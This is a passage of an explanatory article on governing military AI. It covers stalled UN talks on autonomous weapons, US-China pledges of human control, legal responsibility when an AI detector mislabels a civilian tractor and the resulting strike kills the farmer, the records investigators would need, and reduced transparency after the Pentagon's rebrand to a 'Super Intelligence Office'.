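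About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can also block the result in 2028.

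The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on the rest. It pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty. A treaty without the main makers of autonomous weapons would not bind the armies most likely to use them, though it might still make some uses disreputable.

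The United States and China have also talked directly. In September the United States proposed a mechanism for the two countries to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. After Trump and Xi met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

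These promises differ, because an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds is involved in the decision but may control very little of it. China's phrase covers all AI and does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a written account in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments could quote its wording, although it was not a treaty either.

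### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a detector labels a farmer's tractor as a launcher, an analyst accepts the label, a commander approves the strike, and artillery kills the farmer.

A commander commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind, such as intending to attack a civilian. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a crime. Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that failing to take precautions is not a war crime by itself, but that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Woodcock and Dorsey add that what the commander should have known also matters. Without that standard, commanders would be legally safer if they never read a test report showing that a detector confuses tractors with launchers.

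The analyst made the most visible mistake and is the easiest person to blame, and military law can punish carelessness. But if supervisors gave the analyst 86 seconds per target, much of the fault is theirs.

The developer rarely faces prosecution because nobody at the company intended the death. Suing the developer is also difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defence may fit commercial AI models poorly, since the buyer often specifies very little, but it gives developers a good reason to put their warnings in writing.

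The officials who bought the detector without asking for an error rate may have contributed more to the death than the analyst did. They answer mainly to their superiors, auditors and legislators, usually years later. Contracts that forbid the supplier to restrict lawful uses put more of the responsibility on these officials.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in a war, even if it cannot identify a guilty individual, and it owes compensation when they break the law. State responsibility is therefore the best route to accountability when harm results from small, understandable mistakes by several people. But a victim's family would have to show that the army broke the law, and the army holds nearly all the evidence.

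An autonomous weapon selects its target without a human analyst. Commanders can be punished for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If a drone hits a bus, the case against the commander therefore depends on what the commander knew at launch about the weapon, the road and the bus timetable. Someone always decided to launch the weapon and can be questioned, but it may not be possible to convict anyone.

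### Records an investigator would need

An investigator can answer these questions only if people at each stage of the detector's life kept the right records.

| Stage | Record | What it could show about the farmer's death |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Permitted uses, places and error rates | Whether the unit used the detector outside its purpose |
| Purchase | Test and update terms, supplier's warnings | Whether the buyer knew about tractors |
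| Design and training | Model version, sources and labels of images | Whether the training data included tractors |
| Production | Camera and software in each drone | Whether this drone met the specification |
| Testing | All trials, including failures, and who accepted the risk | Which error rate the army considered acceptable |
| Update | What changed, who approved it, when it was installed | Which version was flying |
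| Use | Image, score, sources opened, times and names of approvals | Whether anyone checked the mark |
| Upkeep | Faults and repairs | Whether the lens was dirty or damaged |
| Retirement | A working copy of each model, with its logs | Whether the same image produces the same mark again |

US rules already require part of this. The September 2026 software instruction requires records of models and datasets from developers. Approved AI coding services must also let designated authorities audit their use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Senate bill would also require records of target selection.

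The working copy of the model is the easiest item to lose. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and replaces it every month, the version that marked the tractor may no longer exist when the investigation starts, so the contract has to require the supplier to keep old versions. Bo notes that AI's opacity could seriously hamper investigators, and suggests logs that record each decision and are hard to alter. Although a log can show that an analyst opened the newest image for four seconds, even a perfect one can't show what the analyst thought of it.

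People may also write less if they expect every entry to be used against them. In aviation, the US military addresses this by separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones and protecting what witnesses tell the safety investigators. A repository of AI failures and near misses would probably need similar protection, because an analyst who almost approves a tractor as a target may be the only person who knows about the mistake.

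### Secrecy and the Super Intelligence Office

Outsiders also need to know which officials to ask. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's redesigned website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes, and no longer discloses other positions. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer holds the job and that several other senior posts are empty.

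The new name does not change any law. According to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, the Navy's version of the order leaves existing contracts, archives and legal definitions unchanged. Anyone searching for records of a system will therefore have to look under both names.

Armed forces have good reasons for some secrecy. An enemy who learned that a detector misses vehicles under a certain net would use that net to hide its own. If armed forces published their rules on when a drone breaks off an attack, an enemy would learn how to make it do so. Foreign spies can use staff names to choose whose email to break into.

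The last reason is weak for the director of a programme with more than 100,000 users, because the Pentagon names the admiral who commands its forces in the Middle East, who is surely a more attractive target. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn’t a minor detail" and that removing such information damages trust. A former military official warned that without transparency, people could misuse AI unnoticed. Suppliers, members of Congress and soldiers all need to know who can fix a fault or withdraw a model.

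The Pentagon could publish some facts, such as how many waivers of Directive 3000.09 it has granted and how many strikes hit the wrong target, without helping an enemy much. Committees and inspectors with security clearances could see the rest. The April targeting doctrine is unclassified but still not public, so not all of the current secrecy is due to classification.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the department began a trial in October of AI for classifying and declassifying information. According to the memo behind the trial, outdated procedures for handling secrets cause "dysfunction" that endangers the mission. If the software learns from officials' past decisions, it will also learn to withhold information they withheld without good reason, unless somebody corrects those examples first.
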